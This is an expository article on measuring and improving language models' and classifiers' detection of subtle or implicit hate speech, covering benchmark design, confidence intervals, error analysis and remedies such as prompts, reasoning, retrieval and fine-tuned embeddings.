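A category that seems sensible can turn out to have few examples. Palmer and colleagues searched for 500 texts with distancing, but their annotators found it in only 89 texts in the whole dataset, some of which also contained slurs. Two of the researchers then labelled 98 of the candidates and agreed on 56. They concluded that both their search and their idea of the category had problems, and they made no strong claims about how well models detect distancing.

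### Harmless counterparts

Each category needs harmless texts with the same surface feature, because a model can reach high recall just by flagging that feature. Palmer and colleagues trained BERT on four datasets with yes-or-no labels, and the classifiers flagged 77% to 88% of the offensive texts with slurs. They also flagged 79% to 86% of the texts with reclaimed slurs, so they had mostly learned to spot the words. For adjectives used as nouns, one classifier flagged 40% of the offensive texts and 34% of the harmless ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

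A classifier can do well on ordinary harmless texts and still misjudge harmless texts that oppose prejudice. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a Chinese dataset, also called COLD, and split its harmless test comments into 668 that oppose prejudice and 2,548 others. Their classifier was right about 81% of the whole test set and 89% of the other harmless comments, but only 38% of the comments against prejudice. Many of these comments first acknowledge a prejudice and then reject it, as in a comment that women often face discrimination at work but that this isn't right. The classifier seems to have labeled such comments offensive because of the first half.

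HateCheck has harmless counterparts for many of its hateful categories. Of its 29 tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones, which the researchers wrote by changing a hateful sentence as little as possible. For example, "I hate [group]" becomes "I love [group]". Most sentences come from templates filled with the names of seven groups. Five trained annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

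The table pairs some of the hateful tests with harmless ones that share a feature. It shows the percentage of sentences that Perspective, Google's toxicity service, flagged in December 2020.

| Shared feature | Hateful sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| Strong feeling about a group (hate or love) | 98.6 | 46.0 |
| Dehumanising statement, or a quotation of hate that condemns it | 98.6 | 84.4 |
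| Negation ("[group] lives do not matter" or "No [group] deserves to die") | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Slur, as an insult or reclaimed | 66.0 | 71.6 |

Perspective could tell hateful profanity from harmless profanity almost perfectly. But it flagged nearly all statements containing negation, hateful or not, so its 96% recall on the hateful ones doesn't show that it understood negation. It also flagged a larger share of reclaimed slurs than of hateful ones. Its overall accuracy of 76.6% doesn't reveal these differences.

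SiftNinja, another commercial service, had the opposite weakness. It passed 96% of the harmless sentences with negation but missed 91% of all the hateful sentences, so it passed nearly everything.

Language models also make more errors in some categories than in others. Melis and colleagues ran three small models on HateCheck with various definitions of hate speech and reported average error rates for each test. Llama 3 8B misclassified about 94% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Mistral 7B misclassified about 77% of those and also missed 42% of the implicit insults, a test that wasn't among Llama's 12 worst.

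*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) runs HateCheck on four current models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, using 2,046 pairs of related sentences. A model should give the two sentences different labels in 600 of the pairs and the same label in the other 1,446.

For subtle offence, however, HateCheck's method is more useful than its test sentences. Only one of its 18 tests for hateful content covers implicit hate. That test has 140 sentences, and some are blunt, such as a statement that [group] belong in a zoo. HateCheck leaves out humour because people disagree too much about which jokes are hateful. A model could miss all 140 implicit sentences and still score 96.2% overall, more than the 95.1% that GPT-5-mini scored. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a test rules out a particular weakness but doesn't establish a general strength.

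### Recall with an interval

Recall measured on a small category is partly luck. For example, *Beyond Surface Forms* tested GPT-5.4 with a prompt that did not describe the mechanisms. The model recognised 4 of the 10 posts with codes from another language or script, and 65% of the 331 posts with codes based on similar sounds. Comparing these figures requires knowing how far each could be from the model's recall on a very large number of similar posts.

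The textbook 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the measured recall and *n* is the number of offensive texts in the category. It works badly when *n* is small or *p* is close to 0 or 1. If a model finds all 10 offensive texts in a category, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 10 texts are too few to show that its recall is perfect.

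The Wilson interval avoids this, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that it is more reliable for small samples:

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± (*z* ÷ 2*n*) × √(4*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 4 out of 10, the calculation is

(0.4 + 0.192 ± 0.098 × √(9.6 + 3.84)) ÷ 1.384 = (0.592 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384

which gives an interval from 17% to 69%. For 65% of 331 posts, the interval runs from 59% to 70%. The two overlap, and the first is so wide that these posts can't show whether codes from another language are harder for GPT-5.4. For 10 out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

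The choice of formula for the confidence interval still matters with a few dozen texts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a recall of 88% on 30 texts. The textbook interval is 76% to almost 100%, and the Wilson interval is 72% to 96%.

The same formula works for false alarm rates, with *n* as the number of harmless texts. It also helps in choosing a sample size. If the true recall is near 50%, a margin of ten points either way requires about 90 offensive texts per category, and a margin of five points requires about 380.

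Both formulas assume that the texts are independent, but texts made from the same template are not. HateCheck's 140 implicit sentences appear to be 20 templates, each filled with seven group names. Perspective flagged 85% of the sentences, which gives an interval of 78% to 90% if all 140 count as independent. But Perspective did almost equally well on all seven groups, so it may have treated the seven versions of each template alike. In that case the sample is effectively 20 texts, and the interval is 64% to 95%.

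### Reading the errors

Researchers can count a model's errors in each category to see where it fails, then read those errors to look for the reasons. Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025) did both in *Beyond Binary Moderation*, a study of sexist comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. They asked GPT-4o to sort 1,440 comments into 11 kinds of sexism and misogyny or "neutral", and to explain each answer briefly.

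GPT-4o missed 103 of the 440 harmful comments (23.4%) and flagged six of the 1,000 neutral ones, a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The 1.7% that Dev and colleagues report for false positives is the share of its flags that were wrong (6 of 343).

More than half of the misses came from three categories. The table counts a harmful comment as found if GPT-4o put it in any harmful category, even the wrong one.

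| Category | Comments | Missed | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks on physical appearance | 40 | 22 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| Discrediting someone's skill | 40 | 21 | 48% | 33% to 63% |
| Sexual objectification | 40 | 16 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| The other eight together | 320 | 44 | 86% | 82% to 90% |

(The paper's own list of category sizes adds up to 430 harmful comments, not 440, so the last row may be slightly off.)

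GPT-4o also confused the harmful categories with each other. It put only seven of the 40 discrediting comments in the right category and called 21 neutral, so it must have put the other 12 under other kinds of harm. It labelled 15 sexual harassment comments as hostility to LGBTQ+ people, often because they contained a word for such a group. These confusions don't affect a moderator who only needs harmful comments flagged, but they matter if different kinds of harm lead to different penalties, or if a researcher wants to know whether the model understood the comment.

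The explanations show some real failures of inference. GPT-4o missed the insult in a joke that somebody's mother was so fat that the writer worried about her health, because it took the worry as sincere. One of the six false alarms had a different cause. A commenter asked whether a warning should use the word "slave", a technical term for a component controlled by another, and GPT-4o took the question as a remark about dominating a person.

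Reading the errors can also reveal doubtful gold labels. Dev and colleagues count "Sort Clean Up, Halfling Female, Heads" as a comment that discredits a contributor, but it looks like a note about sorting artwork for a fantasy game. They also count as a miss a remark that questions whether a skirt covers the legs, which could come from a similar discussion. A researcher who finds many such cases should correct the labels, including those of texts the model got right, and then recalculate recall.

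The sample should be random and include correct answers as well as errors. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If none of 30 randomly chosen misses has a doubtful label, as many as 11% of all the misses could still have one.

It can be hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or from the definition it was given. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis by Dragomir (2026), tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with seven definitions of hate speech. The overall scores were fairly stable, but the errors changed with the definition. Some errors persisted under all seven, mostly on texts that depend on context, and Dragomir attributes those to the models. Others could repeat this check with little extra work.

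### Four ways to divide the data

A category can be a device such as irony, a target group, a language or a degree of implicitness. These answer different questions.

| Division | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Device | What kind of inference or knowledge the model lacks | Whether some groups get less protection than others |
| Target group | Unequal protection | Whether the missed texts are subtle or overt |
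| Language | Where a model should not be used without further checks | Whether the language or the choice of texts caused the difference |
| Degree of implicitness | How quickly recall falls as hints become fainter | Why it falls |

Dividing errors by device is the most useful for explaining subtle offence, but it is also the hardest for annotators. In an early round of labelling the GitHub data, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.66 on whether a comment was harmful and 0.42 on which kinds of harm it contained. Dividing errors by degree of implicitness doesn't require annotators to make such judgements if a program scores the texts, as with Wang and colleagues' eight bands, but the score may partly measure something else, such as length.

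The largest recent study by target group is by Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*. They merged 12 English datasets into 46,781 texts and asked models which of nine characteristics each text attacked, if any. The nine are gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, social class and physical appearance, and a text can attack several. The researchers summarised inequality as the largest difference in miss rate between any two characteristics:

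Δ = max |miss rate for *m* − miss rate for *m′*|

With no worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 43 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for Qwen2.5-72B. Adding ten relevant examples reduced the gaps to 27 and 20 points, respectively. Smaller models that the researchers trained for the task had gaps of 19 to 49 points. Detection was consistently weaker for nationality and physical appearance.

Texts that attack two characteristics at once were also a problem. For gender and sexual orientation, Llama's miss rate on texts attacking both differed by as much as 74 points from its rate on texts attacking only one. With ten examples, the largest difference was 16 points. Part of the difference may be because the model has to name two targets instead of one.

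When given no examples, the general models missed only 9% to 15% of the biased texts overall, but they also flagged 53% to 77% of the unbiased ones. Llama Guard 3, the guard model in the study, missed 44% of the biased texts and flagged 18% of the unbiased ones.

These gaps may come from the kind of text in each dataset rather than from the targets themselves. For instance, three of the four datasets that cover physical appearance are collections of stereotypes, which can be harder to detect than open hate. Llama Guard's F1 was 0.90 on one dataset of hateful posts and 0.36 on one of stereotypes. HateCheck allows a fair comparison because it uses the same sentences with different groups in them. A version of BERT trained on one set of tweets classified 35% of HateCheck's template sentences correctly when they were about women, and 69% to 74% when they were about any of the other six groups.

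The same approach only partly works for comparing languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages with tests that broadly match the English ones, but it leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. The categories that depend least on culture are therefore the easiest to compare across languages, but much subtle offence depends heavily on culture.

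Dividing the texts by both device and group would show most clearly where a model fails. It could show, for example, that a model misses irony about one group but not about another. But six devices and seven groups make 42 combinations, and a margin of error of ten points in each would require nearly 4,000 offensive texts, plus the harmless ones.

### False discoveries and unfair categories

The more categories a researcher checks, the more likely it is that one looks bad by chance. Suppose a model's true recall is 80% in each of 20 categories, and each category has ten offensive texts. There is about a 49% chance that at least one category will show a recall of 50% or less. If a paper reported only that category, readers would wrongly conclude that the model is worse at it than at the others.

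Majumdar and colleagues' measure has a mild form of this problem because it uses the two most extreme of nine miss rates, and small categories are more likely to have extreme rates. They calculated intervals by bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 random samples from their test texts and recalculating the result each time. The intervals show how much the gap varies, but bootstrapping doesn't remove the tendency to overstate it.

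One remedy is to widen the intervals by dividing the usual 5% error allowance by the number of categories. With 11 categories, the 95% intervals become 99.5% intervals, and GPT-5.4's recall of 4 in 10 has an interval of 11% to 77%. A better remedy, where more texts are available, is to test the model again on new texts from the suspicious category. The three weak categories in the GitHub study are also the worst of 11, so recall would probably be slightly higher on new comments. But luck is unlikely to explain a recall of 45% on 40 comments when overall recall is 77%.

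Categories can also favour the method being tested. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, the prompt describing the researchers' own mechanisms beat the best alternative by 36 points on ciphers, a category they had defined themselves. Across all the English posts, it was only 3.8 points more accurate than the best older list. The overall comparison is fairer because the annotators decided whether a post was coded before they assigned any mechanism. The comparison on Chinese reviews, where the advantage was 3.6 points, is also fairer because another team had labelled the reviews.

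Adjusting a prompt on the test texts creates a similar bias. Dev and colleagues went through 20 versions of their prompt. After reading GPT-4o's errors, they renamed a category, rewrote definitions and added examples similar to comments the model had got wrong. Its F1 on comments that blame victims rose from 0 to 0.86. Some of this improvement must be real, but they measured it on the same comments that had guided the revisions, and they acknowledge a risk of overfitting. They could have avoided most of the problem by revising the prompt on half of the comments and reporting results only on the other half.

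### What a published result should report

At a minimum, a paper that claims a model can or can't detect subtle offence should report:

- the definition of each category, and whether the researchers chose it before or after seeing results
- where the texts came from, and whether any model helped to select or write them
- the number of offensive and harmless texts in every category, including categories too small to support a conclusion
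- recall and the false alarm rate for every category, with 95% intervals
- how often annotators disagreed in each category
- the exact model version, the prompt and any threshold, and whether the researchers adjusted them on the same texts
- a random sample of errors, with the gold label and the model's answer.

For GPT-4o and remarks on physical appearance, the entry would list 40 offensive comments and a recall of 45%, with an interval of 31% to 60%. The false alarm rate would be blank because Dev and colleagues drew their 1,000 neutral comments at random from ordinary discussions. Those comments can't be used to measure how often GPT-4o would flag a harmless comment about somebody's clothes.

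## What improves the detection of subtle offence?

A remedy works if the model finds more subtle offence without flagging much more harmless text, and still does so on texts from other sources. Few studies measure all of this, and many report only accuracy or F1, which can hide missed offence.

### Telling the model what counts

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Melis and colleagues took a definition of hate speech that already listed group characteristics and added a sentence saying that hate speech can be implicit and use coded language, irony, stereotypes or misinformation. Mistral 7B's macro-F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.81 on HateCheck and by a similar amount on the deliberately difficult posts. It hardly changed on ordinary social media posts, where Mistral did best with no definition. The same sentence lowered Llama 3 8B's score on all three datasets. Definitions generally made Llama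 3 miss less hate but flag more harmless text.

Stating a criterion doesn't ensure that a model applies it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave models one criterion at a time, such as offensive wording or the author's hostile intent. To create reference labels for each criterion, they had GPT-4.1 score every text on six features, then applied fixed thresholds to the scores. The table shows recall on 20,000 comments from a public dataset, first against the dataset's own broad label and then against the label for each criterion.

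| Model | Any harm (%) | Offensive wording (%) | Hostile intent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 94 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85 | 92 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 | 83 | 52 |

The wording criterion excluded mild, joking or quoted language, but the models flagged so much of it that their accuracy was only 57% to 63%. With the intent criterion, they mostly failed to flag text that they should have flagged. GPT-5.2's recall on hostile intent ranged from 33% to 90% across four datasets, so a criterion that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

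The low recall figures may partly reflect wrong labels. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with 84% of the intent labels. Gemini's accuracy on intent was 92%, so at most about 11% of the comments can have been labelled "hostile". With so few hostile labels, the models' recall would look much worse than it is if GPT-4.1 had wrongly given that label to even a small share of the harmless comments. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the models on the intent labels without stating the criterion, so the results don't show whether it helped.

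In a Danish test, models caught fewer offensive comments when the prompt included a checklist. Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried eleven prompts on four small models, using comments from Facebook and Reddit. When the prompt listed conditions from the dataset's annotation guidelines, recall fell in all four models, from 26–52% with a plain question to 2–24%. That test had only about 42 offensive comments, but the same thing happened on a larger test with a realistic share of harmless comments. The dataset counts any profanity as offensive and doesn't separate subtle comments from overt ones, so subtle offence may not account for the drop.

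### Examples and reasoning

Adding examples to a prompt looked very effective in 2024. In *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave four models one hateful and one harmless example from the same dataset as the texts the models had to judge. On *Latent Hatred*, Claude 3 Haiku's F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.72 and Llama 3 8B's from 0.37 to 0.73, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B gained only about 0.03 each.

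The biggest gains probably have little to do with understanding hate. Half the test texts were hateful, so Claude 3 Haiku's F1 score of 0.16 suggests that it hardly ever gave a usable answer of "hateful", perhaps because it refused. The examples may mainly have shown it how to answer. The researchers published only F1 for this experiment. If they computed it for the hateful class, a program that labelled every text hateful would have scored 0.67.

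Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) report both kinds of error in a more recent paper, *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 statements about six groups, taken from ToxiGen, a dataset in which nearly all the hate is implicit.

| Method | Recall (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 42 | 2 |
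| Examples in the prompt | 51 | 4 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 59 | 5 |
| Consulting a "community agent" | 75 | 3 |

Here examples and reasoning both helped, though false alarms rose slightly. But reasoning lowered recall in a test of disguised Chinese insults. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments from the social media platform RedNote in which writers had replaced words with others that sound similar. Half were offensive, and the rest were wordplay or typing errors. In all five models tested with and without a request to reason first, the request lowered recall by 5 to 12 points, while false alarms stayed the same or fell.

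One comment appears to say that a building is sheltered from the wind, but read aloud it sounds like an insult to somebody's intelligence and sanity. GPT-4o's written reasoning included the right kind of check, for hidden meanings based on sound, but it didn't recover the insulting words and reported no hidden meaning. The ToxiGen statements aren't disguised this way, which may be why reasoning worked better on them.

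An explanation can affect a language model's verdict only if it comes before the verdict, because the model writes its output from beginning to end. The Danish "chain-of-thought" prompt asks for the verdict first, so it doesn't test reasoning, as Adl Zarabi and colleagues point out. Gemma's recall was still higher with this prompt (60%) than with the plain question (40%), probably because fewer of its answers were unusable and counted as "not offensive" (4%, compared with 41% for the plain question).

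### Supplying missing information

Guo and colleagues got better results by giving the model each comment's pronunciation, which its reasoning had lacked, beside the original text. They wrote the pronunciation in Latin letters, without tones.

| Model | Prompt | Recall (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct question | 43.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning first | 37.2 | 2.4 |
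| GPT-4o | With pronunciation | 50.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Direct question | 52.4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning first | 40.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | With pronunciation | 58.0 | 15.6 |

Both models found about 6 percentage points more of the offensive comments and flagged about 1 point more of the harmless ones. GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments. Researchers in an earlier study had dismissed this method after testing it on disguises generated by rules, so its value may depend on how people disguise their words.

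The community agents in the ToxiGen test supply background knowledge instead. A moderator model first judges a text about a known target group. If its confidence is low, the system retrieves Wikipedia pages about that group and uses them to build an agent that gives a second judgement. For a text saying the country should return to how the South used to be, for example, the pages would cover slavery and segregation.

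The 33-point gain in recall over a direct question is large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from Wikipedia, because a second opinion without any retrieved pages might also have helped. When Gajewska and colleagues tested the moderator alone, it found none of the hate against LGBTQ people, although the same model had found 43% of it with a direct question. The test probably counted the moderator's "unsure" answers as misses, which would exaggerate what the agents contributed. Consulting an agent also didn't help with every group. For texts about Black people, recall was 80% with an agent and 82% with ordinary reasoning. The researchers used only one dataset.

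Background written by a language model has helped less on real tweets. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) added it to a classifier for *Latent Hatred*. Macro-F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 with the best way of combining the two, but fell to 0.71 with the worst. The effect on recall for hateful tweets alone is unknown.

Descriptions of how codes work also helped, raising GPT-5.4's recall on coded posts. Supplying the missing premises in soft hate, as Su and colleagues did, helped too, but a platform can't do this unless somebody has already understood the post.

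### Training on meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Embedding models learn to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings and different numbers to texts that only look alike. "You are talking too loudly" and "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" share no words, but a good embedding model can give them similar numbers.

In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) adapted four general embedding models. They put a short instruction before each text, combined the model's output into one list of numbers, and passed it to a small classifier that chose "hate" or "no hate". They trained the embedding model and the classifier together on labelled texts. The table compares their best macro-F1 (out of 100) with the best earlier score they cite. DynaHate is the set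 of deliberately difficult posts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best earlier score | Best embedding model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Hatred* | *Latent Hatred* | 80.6 | 81.7 | +1.1 |
| *Latent Hatred* | *Social Bias Frames* | 67.9 | 77.0 | +9.1 |
| *Latent Hatred* | DynaHate | 63.1 | 72.6 | +9.5 |
| *Latent Hatred* | ToxiGen | 64.5 | 84.8 | +20.4 |
| *Social Bias Frames* | *Social Bias Frames* | 88.9 | 87.0 | −1.8 |
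| *Social Bias Frames* | *Latent Hatred* | 66.3 | 66.4 | +0.1 |
| *Social Bias Frames* | DynaHate | 67.6 | 70.5 | +2.9 |
| *Social Bias Frames* | ToxiGen | 69.9 | 84.0 | +14.1 |

The headline gains of 1.10 and 20.35 points come from the first and fourth rows. When training and test texts come from the same dataset, they share topics, slang and annotators' habits. An older model can learn these patterns and score well, which leaves little room for improvement. On another dataset the patterns no longer help. The previous best model was a version of the small model RoBERTa that Kim, Jin and colleagues had trained to separate hateful tweets from similar harmless ones. It scored 80.6 on *Latent Hatred* but only 64.5 on ToxiGen. NV-Embed, the largest of the embedding models, scored 81.2 and 84.8 on the same two datasets.

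Size can't fully explain NV-Embed's advantage over RoBERTa, a much smaller model. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model that the researchers trained in the same way, is slightly larger than NV-Embed but scored only 71.4 on ToxiGen. Jasper, an embedding model with 2 billion parameters, scored 80.8. Learning to compare meanings before this training therefore seems to matter.

The gains carry over unevenly, though. Training on *Social Bias Frames* improved detection almost not at all on the extremists' tweets. The largest gains were on ToxiGen, whose statements are machine-written and perhaps more uniform.

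Cheremetiev and colleagues report recall only for tests within a single dataset. On *Latent Hatred*, where they counted only implicit hate as hateful, NV-Embed found 79.5% of it and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless tweets. BERTweet, an older model trained on tweets, found 81.8% and wrongly flagged 21.4%. NV-Embed's higher macro-F1 came entirely from fewer false alarms. For the gains across datasets, they report only aggregate scores, which don't show whether the models missed less hate.

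Training also did not remove the reliance on group names. The NV-Embed classifier gave a sentence calling people stupid a 41% probability of being hateful when the subject was "they", and between 53% and 69% when the subject was one of five named groups. Some difference is right, since naming a group changes the meaning, but different scores for the same insult against different groups are harder to justify.

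Training on explanations as well as labels may also help. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes HateCOT, a collection of more than 52,000 abusive texts with written explanations. It reports that training on HateCOT improved results on unfamiliar kinds of abuse, but the survey doesn't give separate figures for subtle text.

### Different methods for different comments

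Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, argue that no single method suits all implicit hate, because some comments require knowledge and others require a guess at the situation. Their system, FAID, divides comments into three categories. In "shallow" ones the intent is easy to see. "Targeted" ones allude to an identifiable person, place or event. "Context-dependent" ones are ambiguous without their setting, like a comment that calls a woman brave for wearing a certain outfit. FAID works as follows:

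1. A small BERT model reads definitions of the categories and then the comment, and fills in a blank with a word that determines the category. The researchers trained it on five examples of each.
2. For a shallow comment, BERT fills in another blank to decide between "hate" and "no hate". This takes a few hundredths of a second.
3. For a targeted comment, a large language model (GPT-4 for English, DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese) first explains the allusion, with no hint about whether the comment is hateful. BERT then judges the comment and the explanation together.
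4. For a context-dependent comment, the large model infers the missing situation and gives a verdict, following a "playbook" of numbered rules.

The researchers built the playbook from ten labelled comments. One agent judged a comment and cited the rules it had used. Another criticised its reasoning and proposed changes to the rules, a third merged the proposals, and a fourth rejected changes that suited only that comment. The first agent then judged the comment again with the new rules, and the cycle repeated until that agent answered correctly or reached a limit.

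The table shows accuracy by category on two English datasets and two Chinese ones. "Quick" means the method for shallow comments.

| Dataset | Shallow, quick | Targeted, quick | Targeted, FAID | Context-dependent, quick | Context-dependent, FAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Bias Frames* | 81.6 | 66.6 | 84.5 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| *Latent Hatred* | 63.7 | 60.4 | 81.2 | 60.4 | 68.1 |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 79.5 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 60.7 | 69.5 |
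| ProsCons (Chinese) | 89.8 | 87.7 | 93.4 | 85.6 | 91.0 |

The special methods improved accuracy by 5 to 21 points over the quick one. Even for shallow comments, the playbook was 4 to 7 points more accurate than the quick method on three of the four datasets, but it took seconds or longer per comment. Sorting by hand instead of with BERT would have added at most about 3 points to overall accuracy, so sorting is not the main weakness.

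The paper gives no recall or false alarm rate, but its overall scores allow a partial check. If *E* is the share of comments that a system misjudges and *C* is the share that are hateful and caught, then F1 = 2*C* ÷ (2*C* + *E*), which gives

*C* = F1 × *E* ÷ (2 × (1 − F1))

On *Latent Hatred*, FAID had an accuracy of 69.6% and an F1 of 0.715, which implies that the hateful comments it caught made up about 38% of the test set. DuPL, a rival system in which language model agents argue about a comment's possible hateful elements, had an accuracy of 66.9% and an F1 of 0.740, which implies 47%. By the same measure, DuPL also caught more on *Social Bias Frames* (45% to 41%) and State_ToxiCN (55% to 34%), while FAID caught more on ProsCons (46% to 34%).

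FAID was more accurate than DuPL on all four datasets, but its recall was lower on three of them. Both systems faced the same hateful comments, so FAID must have achieved its higher accuracy on those three by raising fewer false alarms. These inferences assume that all the F1 scores are for the hateful class, as the paper states. The difference on *Social Bias Frames* is small enough to be due to chance.

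It is also uncertain whether FAID's gains would carry over to new comments. The BERT model for targeted comments trains partly on the test set. It predicts labels for the test comments, retrains on one part of them after another, and finally trains on those whose predicted labels its successive versions agree on. This process doesn't use the true labels, but it adapts the model to the same comments the researchers score it on. A platform could do the same with a stored batch of posts, but not with a post that has just arrived.

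FAID's accuracy also depends heavily on the large language model it uses. On *Social Bias Frames*, it was 82% with GPT-4 but 69% with Llama 3 8B, which scored 67% without FAID.

### What human reviewers can catch

People who know the language can catch many disguised insults that models miss. Three native speakers labelled the Chinese comments independently and agreed closely on which were offensive (kappa 0.82), although Guo and colleagues had removed comments that were unclear without context. Reviewers can also clear quotations, reclaimed slurs and jokes that a model wrongly flagged.

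Moderators who read only the comments a model flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses. GPT-4o, asked directly, missed 141 of the 250 offensive Chinese comments and flagged six harmless ones, so these moderators could have corrected only six of its 147 errors. Missed posts have to reach moderators another way, such as through users' reports, random checks or low confidence scores, though confidence is a poor guide to subtle offence. Hateful posts are so rare that random checks are useful mainly for estimating how much a model misses.

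Reviewers need the context as well as the text. When Zhang and colleagues' annotators judged hostile intent from the text alone, two annotators gave the same answer only 71% of the time. One comment that FAID labelled harmless said that a woman who won a quick promotion must know how to communicate with male bosses. Most readers would take that as a sexual insinuation, but it could be sincere praise in a discussion of negotiating skills. A moderator can tell which was meant only by reading the post it answers.

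Useful context includes the earlier messages, any linked article, what the writer has said about belonging to the group, and the platform rule being applied. Reviewers also need background knowledge to understand codes and historical allusions. Gajewska and colleagues cite research showing that moderators from outside a targeted community often miss coded discrimination against it. Hiring people from every such community is expensive, and the work can exhaust them.

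A model can supply some of this background by explaining its verdict, and the survey of abuse detection recommends such explanations as support for moderators. But Muti and colleagues found that models often reach a correct verdict with a wrong explanation, so a fluent explanation could mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the reference. Giving the reviewer the source, such as the article or glossary entry, would be safer than giving only the model's interpretation. None of the studies described here compares reviewers' accuracy with and without such help.

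### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Recall on subtle text | False alarms | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and definitions | The model applies a different rule | Depends on the model | Fell for Mistral, rose for Llama 3 | Gains on some datasets only |
| Examples | Unclear task or answer format | Up 9 points on ToxiGen | Up 1 point | Not tested |
| Reasoning first | An inference the model doesn't make | Up 17 points on ToxiGen, down 5 to 12 on Chinese disguises | Up 2 points on ToxiGen, level or down on disguises | Inconsistent |
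| Pronunciation | Wording the model can't decode | Up about 6 points | Up 1 point | Not tested |
| Community agents | Missing background knowledge | Up 33 points on ToxiGen | Up 1 point | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned embeddings | Cues that work in only one dataset | Down 2 points against BERTweet on *Latent Hatred* | Down 7 points | Macro-F1 up by 0.1 to 20 points |
| FAID | Several causes in one dataset | Apparently below DuPL on three of four datasets | Apparently lower on those three | Not tested |
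| Human review with context | An unknown situation or speaker | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

An operator should therefore find out why a model misses a kind of text before choosing a remedy. If it misses puns, showing it the pronunciation takes little effort, while asking it to reason may make detection worse. If it understands an allusion when asked but still passes the post, a clearer rule is worth trying before more background information. These remedies won't help with a remark that is offensive only as a reply to another post, unless the model or the moderator also sees that post.
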